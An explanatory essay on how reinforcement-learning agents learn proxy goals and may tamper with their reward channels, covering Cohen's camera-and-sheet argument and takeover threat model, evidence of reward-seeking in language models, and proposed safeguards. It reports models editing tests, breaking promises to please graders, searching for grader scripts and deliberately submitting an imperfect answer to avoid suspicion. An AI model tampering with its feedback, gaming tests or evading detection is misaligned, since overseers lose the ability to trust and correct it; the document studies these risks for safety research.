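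Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices on a larger scale. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents then went through a second stage of training with a different object. The main analysis covered 108 training sequences, and another 190 sequences included objects that earned no reward. Brown and Young tested each agent in 276 kinds of maze, one for each possible pair of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first over 100 episodes.

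The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent, although they had never had to choose between most of these objects during training. The researchers gave each object a single score, like a chess rating. The scores predicted which of two objects an agent would favour in about 90 per cent of the pairs they had left out when calculating the scores.

On average, shape influenced the agents more than colour, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem. But the effect depended on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the least influence, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. A general rule that networks prefer colour or shape would therefore poorly predict which proxy an agent will learn.

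Earlier training also mattered. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the features of the rewarded object until their total reaches a target. To see how this works, suppose that the target is 1, all values start at zero, and the network learns every feature equally easily:

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
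|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Training on the red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 0.5 each. When the red cross replaces it, red already supplies half the target, so red and cross each gain half of the remaining 0.5. This leaves the cross with 0.25, half the value it would have had without the first stage. If offered a blue diamond and a blue cross, this agent would favour the diamond, although its latest training had rewarded only crosses.

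The trained networks showed the same effects. Features from the first stage kept their value after the second, while features common to both stages gained value and held back the learning of new ones. Training order mattered strongly only if the two objects shared a feature.

The model also shows how a distinguishing object helps. Suppose a red plus sign, which earns nothing, is added to the maze with the red cross. If the features are equally learnable, training pushes the agent towards crosses in proportion to the chance that it fails to reach the cross, but towards red only in proportion to the chance that it reaches neither object. Once the agent always reaches one of them, the value of red stops rising, while the value of crosses continues to rise and that of plus signs falls.

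Brown and Young fitted the full model to 298 agents, allowing features to differ in how easily the network learned them. Where an agent had a clear preference, the model identified the preferred object about 88 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 87 per cent for a version that left out the order of training and 77 per cent for one that used only the latest stage. So an agent's whole training history helps to predict its goal, but the order of the stages adds little on average. The model was almost as accurate on training sequences that the researchers had left out when fitting it.

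These numbers come from one network design in simple mazes, with a single random starting point for each agent. They suggest that designers could sometimes predict which proxy a network will learn, but only after measuring how similar networks respond to the features in question.

### What it costs to find the levels

In a computer game, designers can move the coin in as many levels as they like with almost no effort. But if a physical robot trains for 10,000 evenings and needs the same 10 per cent share as the corner maze, somebody has to put dirt under a rug 1,000 times. An adversary that reused a few informative evenings would save much of the work of finding them, but the robot would still have to go through each repetition unless the designers had a good simulator.

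Placing coins at random separates the coin from the end wall, the right-hand side and the act of moving right all at once, so designers don't need to know which of these proxies the agent has learned. But many features besides the coin's position can stay fixed throughout training. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's dinners with friends before the COVID-19 pandemic. During the pandemic, it might keep booking restaurants when she would prefer a video call, because she had always preferred to meet in restaurants during its training.

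A language model may be able to help with the search. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) showed GPT-4 Turbo examples of a mouse's behaviour in mazes with cheese near the top right corner and asked how the training might fail. In 80 per cent of queries, the response noted that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. However, Langosco and colleagues had already described this flaw in the same maze, so their description may have been in the model's training data.

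Nait El Barj and Sautory then considered designers who can watch the agent in new mazes but can't train it there, or don't have the correct reward for those mazes. They ran the agent in mazes with randomly placed cheese and had GPT-4 compare pairs of its attempts. They used these comparisons to build a new reward function for the last third of the agent's training in the original mazes. This improved the agent's performance in mazes with randomly placed cheese for seven of ten sizes of the training region and made no difference for the other three.

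One of those three was the smallest region, where the cheese was always in the corner. GPT-4 had judged attempts in which the cheese was far from the corner, but the agent never encountered such a case while learning from those judgements. A better reward function can't correct a habit that never reduces the agent's reward in its training levels.

Another option is to train several networks and ask a person whenever they disagree. Shah and colleagues warn that this may be too cautious if the agent acts only when the networks are unanimous. It could also miss the problem, because the inductive bias may lead all the networks to the same proxy even though their random starting values differ. Langosco and colleagues found consistent behaviour across several random starts, so a group of their CoinRun agents would probably all have run past the coin.

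## What a test reveals when the agent can alter its own feedback

Moving the coin in CoinRun helps because the game still rewards the agent for reaching the coin and never for reaching the end wall, so the reward stays correct in situations that separate the intended goal from the proxy. An agent that can interfere with its own reward channel can create situations in which the reward is wrong, and if it uses them as tests, it will learn the proxy from them.

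### A box, a camera and a sheet of paper

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. Real designers have no such measure, but Cohen explains in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, that he assumes one to show that another problem would remain even if they did. The designers still have to get the number into the agent's computer, so they point a camera at the box, run a program that reads the digits and give the agent the result as its reward.

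Two hypotheses then fit everything the agent has experienced. The intended reading is that the reward is the number on the box, and the proxy is that the reward is the number the camera sees. Holding a sheet of paper with a different number between the box and the camera separates them:

| Situation | Reward if it depends on the box | Reward if it depends on the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Box shows 0.4, nothing in the way | 0.4 | 0.4 |
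| Box shows 0.4, sheet shows 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The agent receives 0.9, because the camera reads the sheet. The intended reading predicted 0.4, so an agent that reasons correctly gives it up.

This test could only favour the proxy, even though the designers have a perfect measure of what they want. The box affects the reward only through the camera, so the agent can change what the camera records without changing the box, but a change to the box makes no difference unless the camera records it. In the cleaning robot's office, by contrast, dirt under a rug could favour either hypothesis, depending on whether an inspector or a sensor supplied the reward.

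The sheet also doesn't show whether the reward depends on the camera's image, the signal that travels down the wire or the value stored in the computer's memory. The interviewer asked why the agent wouldn't then alter its own memory. Cohen answered that doing only this would be a poor plan, since people could notice and switch the agent off. He added that once the agent is almost certain of high rewards, unfamiliar actions such as taking its own computer apart put those rewards at risk. Further tests therefore become less valuable as the agent's prospects improve.

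### The six assumptions

Cohen restates the argument's assumptions in an essay, *AI X-Risk >35% Mostly Based on a Recent Peer-Reviewed Argument* (Cohen, 2022). In plain terms, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about how its environment works, including where its reward comes from.
2. It probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
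3. It probably doesn't begin with a strong bias towards the intended reading and against the proxy.
4. A test that separates the two readings is possible, and its cost is small according to both of them.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough choice of actions.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent in a game, if winning is possible.

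The first four assumptions lead to the test, and the last two concern what the agent does with the result. An agent that wants to keep a high number in front of the camera for as long as possible has to stop people from removing the sheet or switching the agent off. Cohen argues that it would also keep using resources to make its reward more secure, even if this only reduced the chance of failure from one in a million to one in ten million. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the outcome as a competition for energy that people would lose, leaving them none for growing food. One reader of the essay accepted that advanced agents may interfere with their rewards, but couldn't see how the catastrophe followed without further assumptions.

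The fifth and sixth assumptions also affect whether the test is worth running. If people would take the sheet down after one step, the agent could use what it learned for only one step. Cohen doubts that his argument applies to agents too weak to take control, because people would shut them down as soon as they did anything that looked bad.

### How likely the proxy is, and how cheap the test

Under the break-even condition, the test's value is proportional to the probability the agent assigns to the proxy. The third and fourth assumptions therefore have to be considered together, because a test that gives up little reward can be worth running even when the agent thinks the proxy is unlikely, while one that gives up a lot may not be.

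Cohen expects an agent to favour hypotheses with shorter descriptions. Suppose its prior halves with each extra bit, so a proxy that takes five more bits to describe than the intended reading has a probability of about 1 in 33. Suppose also that the box stays at 0.4, that the agent gives up one step's reward to prepare the sheet, and that it can then collect a reward of 1 at every step if the proxy is correct. The test is worthwhile if more than 22 steps remain. If the proxy takes 30 extra bits, its probability is about one in a billion, and more than 700 million steps must remain.

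Cohen thinks the gap will usually be small for agents that work in the real world. An agent that already has to understand cameras and computers to do its job needs few extra words to describe a reward that comes from a camera. He also argues that an agent that dismissed the proxy without evidence would probably dismiss other reasonable hypotheses too, making it less competent in general.

His argument that easy tests exist relies on the number of actions a capable agent can choose from. Anyone who denies that such a test exists is making a claim about all of those actions, which he thinks people will seldom be able to justify. Holding up the sheet of paper is one easy test, since the agent loses only the effort of preparing it. If the reward depends on the box, the sheet changes nothing, but if it depends on the camera, a high number on the sheet raises the reward at once. The agent could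 even get the evidence without running a test, if something accidentally blocked the camera's view.

However, people may notice the sheet. Suppose they would then switch the agent off for good, so that it lost 0.4 on every remaining step. The total loss would grow with the number of steps left, as it did with the feared disaster in the storeroom. With the proxy's probability at 1 in 33, the test is a bad choice if the chance of being caught is above about 4 per cent, however many steps remain. Supervision can thus make testing a bad choice without making it impossible, provided the agent has no innocent-looking way to test. Cohen doubts that people could rule out every such way.

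In the essay he gives deliberately optimistic personal estimates of how often his assumptions will fail for extremely advanced agents whose developers make no effort to avoid the assumptions. He sees a 30 per cent chance that the fourth assumption fails for at least 30 per cent of these agents, and a 25 per cent chance that the third fails for at least 35 per cent. He expects a short planning horizon to be a straightforward way to cast doubt on the fourth assumption.

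### Why a chess program wouldn't bother

Cohen's example of an agent that wouldn't run the test is a program that has only ever seen chess boards and played chess. The intended hypothesis is that the world is a chess board and reward comes from winning. To consider the proxy, the program would have to suppose that a computer on some planet simulates chess games, and that reward comes from a memory cell that records who has won. The proxy hypothesis takes so much longer to describe that a rational agent would spend no time on it.

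The program would also struggle to find a test. Its only actions are chess moves, so it might have to arrange its pawns into a message for the people watching. The third and fourth assumptions both fail here, and an agent with unlimited patience and perfect reasoning could keep playing chess as its designers intended.

Designers might therefore try to keep useful agents in similarly small worlds. Cohen mentions AlphaTensor, which searches a limited set of possibilities for better ways to multiply matrices. Its results are useful in the real world, although the program needs no knowledge of that world. But a person first had to see that solving this small problem would be valuable. Cohen expects very advanced agents to become better than people at finding such problems, which would leave operators with little reason to confine them. He also expects developers to build many agents on existing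 models of the world, which would make the proxy easy to describe. Both are forecasts about what developers will find profitable, so the third assumption could fail widely if developers chose differently.

### Telling the agent that some rewards don't count

One of the interviewers suggested holding the sheet in front of the camera a few times during training and telling the agent to ignore those rewards. Suppose the designers use a button to mark those rewards as invalid. Cohen replied that the data would still fit a slightly longer proxy, in which the reward is the number the camera sees unless someone presses the button. This proxy can predict any reward for the marked occasions, because the agent receives no valid reward that could contradict it.

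Marking rewards therefore makes the proxy more complicated but doesn't refute it. If the exception took ten bits to describe, it would divide the proxy's odds by about a thousand, and the 22 steps in the earlier example would become about 22,000. Cohen wants researchers to investigate whether designers could add enough complications to make an agent dismiss the proxy from the start. Marking a thousand more rewards with the same button wouldn't achieve this, because a single exception covers them all.

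The designers could correct the reward instead of cancelling it. Whenever something blocked the camera, a person could read the box and type in its number. The agent would learn that its reward doesn't always match the camera's reading, but it could suppose that the reward is whatever number reaches the computer, whether from the camera or the keyboard. To test this, it would have to interfere with the typing.

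Cohen makes the same argument about agents that infer a goal from recordings of people's behaviour. One reliable effect of people's actions is that recordings of human-like actions reach the agent's machine, so the agent might conclude that this was their purpose. It would then have a reason to control what enters the machine. Changing the kind of feedback changes what the agent would interfere with, but doesn't remove the ambiguity.

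### Whether trained agents aim at reward

The argument so far assumes an agent that tries to maximize reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objected to this assumption in a 2022 post, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. He argued that the training process uses reward to strengthen whatever computations produced that reward. A robot trained with rewards for clean floors might come to pursue clean floors, or mopping, without ever representing reward. It would then have no reason to find out what its reward depends on.

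A host of Hear This Idea compared this to breeding dogs. Picking the best dog from each litter eventually produces dogs that are good at a task, but the dogs don't need to know about the selection or want to be selected.

Cohen answers with tasks in which an agent has to learn what counts as success while it acts. Suppose the agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use its first attempts at each game to find out what raises the score, and the rest to raise it. Such an agent treats the score as evidence about its goal. Whether it wants points for their own sake or for some deeper reason, it will form hypotheses about where they come from and test them. Cohen also argues that an agent that found this strategy effective in games would at least consider it elsewhere.

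A reader's comment on Cohen's essay suggests how an agent could consider the strategy and still reject it. A monk may suspect that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation, yet refuse to try them because he expects them to change what he cares about. He judges the test by his present goals, so he counts that change as a loss. The break-even condition omits this loss because it assumes that the agent wants the same thing before and after the test.

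The same reader pointed out that such an agent might still interfere with its reward channel. Turner's post quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI would probably want control of a reward button to prevent unwanted changes to its values. In that case, the agent would seize the channel to protect a goal it already had, not because a test had taught it the proxy.

The hosts also raised evolution, which selected people for having descendants without giving most of them that aim. Cohen replied that evolution is slow and is shaped only by lives that people actually live. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent to have had much effect on human motives. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could simulate cases like this, which distinguish a goal from its proxy, and adjust the policy before any of them occurred.

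Cohen's video games show that some capable agents must treat feedback as evidence about their goal, but not that ordinary training produces such agents. The network that kept following a bad guide could observe its penalties but didn't use them. Cohen regards such failures as a limit on an agent's abilities that better training would remove. Experiments can partly settle whether it does so in practice.

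### Language models and their graders

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied the question in language models. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader often scores a model's answers. The researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They could not detect this just by watching, because a model that does what its users want and a model that does what the grader rewards behave identically whenever the two agree.

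More varied training may not distinguish a model that pursues the intended goal from one that pursues the grader's judgement. Moving the coin exposed agents that ran to the wall, because running to the wall then earned no reward. But the grader also scores every situation designers add to training. A model that correctly predicts the grader's judgement earns full reward in every one of these situations, so training never penalizes it for pursuing that judgement.

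Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, including blog posts, memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then worked on the same programming tasks. If the first copy wrote more comprehensions than the second, the model was following the grader's preference rather than the users'.

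The documents had to give both parties' preferences because, in early trials that gave only one party's, models tended to infer that others wanted the same thing. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because models could recognise this as a test. One model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, which started from a model that already favoured the grader.

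They then examined four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They compared the grader's influence with that of users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional European laws on coding style. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence rose during training in all three comparisons. Comparisons that left out the grader changed little. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

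Another experiment concerned honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could complete its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and the other set reversed this. The models broke the promise at these rates:

| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
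|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The experiment showed that the late snapshot mostly kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and mostly broke it when it believed the opposite, whatever OpenAI's leaders wanted. The experiment didn't turn an honest model into a dishonest one, because the late snapshot had broken the promise at close to the higher rate before it saw any documents. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

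Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks in a way that led them to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating models had probably learned something more general than how to edit them.

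These results count against the strong version of Turner's objection, that training by reward gives a model no reason to care about what gets rewarded. However, the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, o3's. Most of the tasks were short and simple, and the researchers had to refine their documents many times before the method worked reliably. The results also can't show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

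In these experiments, the researchers supplied the belief, so models didn't have to run a test to form it. But models sometimes look for this information themselves. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late snapshots of o3 searched for the grader or opened its script in up to a third of runs. Højmark and colleagues also cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that assesses AI systems, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

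A software agent can open a file in almost no time, so the fourth assumption is plausible for such agents, at least when nobody is watching. Some models also seem to account for the risk of detection. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

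### Judging plans by the current reward function

If a test can teach an agent the wrong goal, designers might build an agent that has nothing to learn about its goal. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe a principle called current-RF (reward function) optimization. The agent predicts each plan's outcome and scores that outcome with its current reward function, even if the plan would replace that function.

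Suppose a cleaning robot could rewrite its reward function to give 100 for a dirty floor. A robot that judged plans by the rewards it would later receive, whatever function produced them, would rate this plan highly. A robot that judged plans by its current function would predict a dirty floor, score it as 0 and reject the plan.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes changing the reward function from a second kind of tampering, in which the agent alters the information that goes into the function. If the current function gives 1 whenever the sensor reads zero, covering the sensor with a sheet of paper scores 1, so using the current function doesn't rule out this second kind.

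In his essay, Cohen criticises both parts of this approach. He thinks an agent altering its reward function is barely a problem if the agent plans with a world model and already knows that function. Such an agent doesn't need to model the function, so it never considers that its actions could change it. He also notes that the proposed solution to the second kind of tampering requires a known environment, and nobody can write down a complete and accurate model of the real world for an agent to use.

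He also shows that a fixed function can hide the original problem. Designers could add the reward to the agent's observations and give the agent a simple function that reads it out. The agent would then know its reward function perfectly and never want to change it. But it would still have to work out how the number gets into its observations, and would face the same choice between the box and the camera.

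### Agents that decline the test

The second assumption fails for a pessimistic agent that Cohen designed with Marcus Hutter. The agent keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses that fit its past observations. It scores each plan by the lowest reward any of these hypotheses predicts, then picks the plan with the highest score. Plans with unfamiliar actions tend to score badly because at least one hypothesis in a large enough set will predict that the action goes wrong.

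For example, suppose the agent considers three hypotheses about its reward at each step:

| Hypothesis | Probability | Carry on working | Hold up the sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward depends on the box | 89% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Reward depends on the camera | 10% | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Touching the equipment ends all reward | 1% | 0.4 | 0 |

An agent that averages over the hypotheses expects about 0.45 from holding up the sheet and 0.4 from its usual work, so it runs the test even without counting the value of what it would learn. The pessimistic agent compares the worst cases, 0 for holding up the sheet and 0.4 for its usual work, and keeps working. It may think the camera hypothesis is quite likely, but it never finds out whether the hypothesis is true.

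The pessimistic agent's learning is incomplete by design. A dogmatic prior can also stop an agent from experimenting, but only if it makes disaster seem likely, whereas the pessimistic agent can be stopped by any disaster plausible enough to stay in its set of hypotheses.

To limit how much reward the agent loses through this caution, Cohen gives it a mentor, who could be a person. Whenever all the options look bad, the agent asks the mentor to act and observes what happens. It gradually rules out the hypotheses that wrongly predict the mentor's actions will lead to disaster, and eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor does. Cohen expects it could do better than people, since some improvements are so similar to what it has already seen that no plausible hypothesis predicts harm. How much better depends on how many hypotheses the designers make it take seriously. With fewer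 hypotheses, the agent is more willing to try to improve on its mentor, but also more willing to use the sheet.

The theoretical version would take too much computation to run. Marc Rigter and colleagues independently developed a similar but practical method called RAMBO, which trains two neural networks against each other. One chooses actions to maximize reward, and the other models the environment, predicting as little reward as it can while still fitting past data. Rigter's team tested RAMBO on fixed sets of recorded data, so the agent couldn't run experiments during training. Cohen thinks a larger version might be safe and better than people at its tasks, but nobody has shown this.

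A quantilizer avoids the test in another way, by imitating only the human actions with high expected reward. For instance, it might choose at random from the top tenth of likely human actions. If people never hold up sheets of paper in front of the camera, a quantilizer that models them perfectly never does either.

A good imitator should be unsure what people would do in an unfamiliar situation, so it might give a probability of one in a million to actions that nobody would take. A quantilizer that chooses from the best tenth will rarely select these actions, but one that chooses from the best trillionth can select almost anything, so it has the same incentive as an ordinary agent to run the test. Cohen suggests that the imitator could instead ask for more demonstrations when it is unsure.

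### The rule for reading a test

A test shows the agent what its feedback depends on in the situation where it runs the test. The result favours the intended goal only if the feedback still follows that goal when the agent tries something unusual. If a supervisor lifts the rugs before grading the cleaning robot's work, a robot that tries hiding dirt there will learn that this doesn't raise its grade. But if the robot can also write its own grades into the supervisor's records, an equally careful test will teach it that it can get good grades without cleaning.

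## How the planning horizon changes the outcome

A careful test can teach an agent the proxy, so designers have reason to care whether their agent runs such a test. They can influence this by changing the agent's horizon, but people use "horizon" for three different quantities.

### Three quantities called the horizon

"Horizon" may refer to the span of reward an agent counts (the planning horizon), how far ahead it can predict (the lookahead depth), or the number of steps before the task ends (the length of an episode or deployment). The number of steps does not depend on what the agent values or can predict.

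All three affect the decision to test. The storeroom test costs 10 and is worth 0.2 for every evening on which the robot can use the answer, so it needs more than 50 of them to pay. Those evenings have to happen, and the robot has to count them. Suppose someone has also locked the storeroom, so that the robot must fetch a key first:

| Evenings the robot counts | Evenings left in its job | Steps it can predict | Value of the test | Decision |
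|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 200 | Test |
| 30 | 1,000 | 10 | 6 | Don't test |
| 1,000 | 30 | 10 | 6 | Don't test |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 200, but the robot can't work this out | Don't test |

The robot with 30 evenings left in its job is right to decline, since nobody would use the answer for long enough. The robot that counts only 30 evenings also reasons correctly, but its office could have used the answer for years. The robot that predicts a single step makes a mistake by its own standards, because it values all 1,000 evenings but foresees only that fetching the key will leave it holding a key.

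### Tests that need preparation

Some experiments become possible only after work that yields no information by itself, such as building a microscope to study cells. In *Capability-Gated Planning*, Hassoon and Dredze (2026) call such actions constructive and show that planners with limited lookahead can neglect them.

The proof uses a problem in which an agent tries to determine whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1, reaching a set level of confidence at the lowest cost. A weak test is always available at a cost of 1, and its result is correct with probability (1 + s)/2. The agent can also complete a chain of preparatory steps and then run a precise test, which costs 1 and reveals the bit with certainty.

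If s is 0.02, the weak test is correct 51 per cent of the time, and the agent needs about 3,300 weak tests on average to reach 95 per cent confidence. Three preparatory steps at 3 each, followed by the precise test, would cost 10 in total.

The theorem covers planners that rank actions by the information they expect to gain within d steps, relative to the cost. Suppose the chain has d + 1 steps. Starting the chain doesn't change what the planner could learn within d steps, so the first preparatory step has a cost but no expected information gain. The weak test offers some information, so the planner ranks it higher. The planner faces the same comparison after each test, so it never starts the chain.

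Halving s roughly quadruples the number of weak tests but doesn't change the cost of the chain. So for any lookahead depth, there is a problem on which these planners' cost is a hundred times the lowest possible, and another on which it is a million times. A planner that looked two steps further would solve either problem, but it would fail in the same way on one with a long enough chain.

In another version, a second hidden bit may reverse the weak test's result. The agent can't tell the two bits apart however often it repeats the weak test, just as the cleaning robot can't separate the floor from the sensor on ordinary evenings. A planner that never prepares therefore never reaches the required confidence. This version also has to assume that the planner doesn't choose preparation when two actions tie.

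Unlike the cleaning robot, these planners prefer any information to none, however much effort it takes, so they can't decide that an answer isn't worth having. A robot that maximized reward would go back to work instead of running 3,300 weak tests. But it would also never learn the answer if its planning horizon ended at fetching the key.

Hassoon and Dredze tested their result on simulated circuits. The agent had to work out the function of a component that it could measure properly only after building two tools, each of which used 3 units of a budget of 30. A planner that considered only the information from its next action never built a tool and failed on all 100 circuits. When they made the weak tests informative enough, the same planner succeeded every time.

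The researchers then varied the lookahead depth, H, and the number of tools. The planner succeeded only when the chain of tools was shorter than H. For example, a depth of 4 was enough for three tools, since the precise test took the fourth step. However, they had programmed the planner to start building only when the precise test lay within its lookahead, so the pattern illustrates the theorem but doesn't independently confirm it.

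Their remedy, CG-Plan, works backwards from the question. It adds the cost of the cheapest missing preparations to the estimated cost of the evidence afterwards. It then compares this total with the cost of answering the question directly, and chooses the cheaper route. On the circuits that needed two tools, CG-Plan estimated a cost of 6.1 at the start, including 6 for the tools. It answered correctly on all 100 circuits, at an average cost of 9.2.

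When the estimate left out the cost of preparation, the agent never built a tool. Leaving out the cost of evidence instead led it to build both tools and then spend the rest of its budget on uninformative tests.

A deeper search can also find the chain, but it takes more computation. With 11 possible actions, an exhaustive search had to examine 135 possibilities at a depth of 2 and 18,661 at a depth of 4, while CG-Plan compared about 11 at each decision. A method that sampled possible futures succeeded with 300 samples per decision for chains of up to four tools, but it needed 3,000 for a chain of five.

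Occasionally acting at random was much less effective. When the weak tests were almost useless, an agent that chose a random action a tenth of the time failed in every run, even with ten times the usual budget. When 64 useless tools were also available at each stage, it built 24 tools on average, most of them useless.

CG-Plan relies on the agent knowing what each preparation makes possible. A robot that doesn't know which door the key opens can't include the key in its estimate. Hassoon and Dredze built their examples to contain long chains, so their results don't show how common such chains are elsewhere.

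Better planning of preparatory steps can help an agent discover either a proxy or the intended goal. To learn that its reward comes from a camera's image, a robot may have to find the camera, write a number on a sheet of paper and hold it up close to the camera. A robot that plans only a few steps ahead may not run this test, just as it may not enter the storeroom.

### Acting before observing

Language models can also commit to a decision before gathering the evidence they need. In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026) created simulated tasks in which a model has to uncover hidden information and then make decisions that limit its later options. They compared Qwen3.6-35B-A3B before and after reinforcement learning on such tasks.

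In one task, the model had to stock a shelf over seven periods from a shared budget. The profit on each of eight items changed over time, and the model could see an item's profits only by inspecting it. Before training, the model wrote that it needed to inspect the items but started buying after inspecting four. It ran out of money before the most valuable item reached its peak, and scored 0. After training, the model inspected all eight items, planned for all seven periods and got the top score of 1.

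The untrained model sometimes tested too much instead. In a task that charged for each inspection, it found the best option after two inspections but went on to inspect all 14, at a total cost of 134. The trained model stopped after eight inspections, which cost 27, and chose the same option. Shen and colleagues present these cases as illustrations and don't estimate how often each mistake occurs.

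Their average scores on five kinds of task suggest that missing information was only a small part of the difficulty:

| How the model met the problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Written out in full, with one answer required | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| Acting step by step, with all the numbers revealed | 0.231 | 0.875 |
| Acting step by step, with the numbers hidden | 0.204 | 0.815 |

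Revealing the numbers raised the untrained model's score by less than 0.03. The model could solve the same problems on paper, but it was poor at carrying out plans with many steps, so the information helped it little. An agent like this might gain almost nothing from a test, even a free one.

Longer tasks didn't make the untrained model plan further ahead. Its average score fell from 0.432 with six items and five periods to 0.085 with eleven of each, while models trained at those sizes scored 0.843 and 0.946, respectively. Items and periods increased together, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of length. The main results also come from a single training run.

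### How people respond to having more choices left

People respond to the number of steps that remain. *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) introduced a game for measuring this, now called the Horizon Task. A player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, each with its own average payout. The player makes four assigned choices, then either one free choice or six.

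The four dictated choices control how much the player knows about each machine. In some games the player sees two payouts from each machine, and in others three from one and one from the other. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* reports that payouts vary around each machine's average with a standard deviation of 8 points.

Suppose the player has seen three payouts from the left machine, averaging 50 points, and one payout of 50 from the right machine. With one choice left, the two machines are equally good. With six left, trying the right machine first adds about 11 points on average over the other five choices, because the player can stay with it if it pays well and switch back if it doesn't. Trying the left machine first adds only about 5.

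Trying the right machine first is worthwhile even if its single payout was almost 4 points below the left machine's average. This calculation assumes that the player knows nothing else about the machines, and it leaves out anything learned after the first free choice.

Wilson and colleagues found that people explored more when they had six choices left than when they had one. Two kinds of exploration both increased. In directed exploration, people deliberately favour the machine they know less about. In random exploration, their choices become more variable, so they pick the apparently worse machine more often.

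*The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that the games with one free choice provide a baseline. Information gained from the last choice is useless, so anyone who still picks the unfamiliar machine may like uncertainty. Comparing the same person's behaviour in short and long games removes much of the effect of this preference.

Later researchers have used the task to study differences between people. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* reports a link between directed exploration and how strongly people discount delayed rewards. This fits the break-even condition, since information is worth less to someone who discounts its later benefits, whereas random exploration doesn't require a person to work out those benefits. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* used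 a version with 128 test games and found less random exploration among older adults. A review by Wilson, Bonawitz and colleagues concludes that many organisms use both kinds of exploration.

The number of remaining choices in these games is part of the task, and players respond to it sensibly. An agent's designers can produce a similar effect by changing how many future rewards the agent counts, even if its job continues for years.

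### Using a short horizon as a safeguard

Cohen suggests giving an agent a short planning horizon to keep it from learning that its reward depends on the reward channel. In the magic box example, the agent needed more than 22 steps to make up the reward it lost by preparing the sheet of paper, so an agent that counted only the next 20 steps would keep working.

This protection depends on the agent losing reward when it runs the test. If a suitable sheet were already lying beside the camera, and using it lost the agent only 0.01 in reward instead of a whole step's reward, the test would be worthwhile even with only one step left afterwards. So a short horizon does little to prevent tests that lose the agent almost no reward, such as a software agent opening the file that contains its grader.

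*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent whose safety doesn't depend on keeping it ignorant. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who gives it rewards. It tries to maximize only the rewards from the current episode, which ends if the operator opens the door.

The agent could use things outside the room only by persuading the operator to leave, and it would then collect no more of the rewards it cares about. So even if it knew that its rewards came from a keyboard, it would gain nothing by persuading the operator to go out and secure its power supply. But it would still have a reason to influence what the operator typed before the door opened.

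An agent with short episodes has little reason to run experiments whose benefits come later, so the design has a human mentor explore for it. The mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, and does so more often when the agent expects to learn a lot by watching. The paper proves that the agent's rewards eventually at least match the mentor's.

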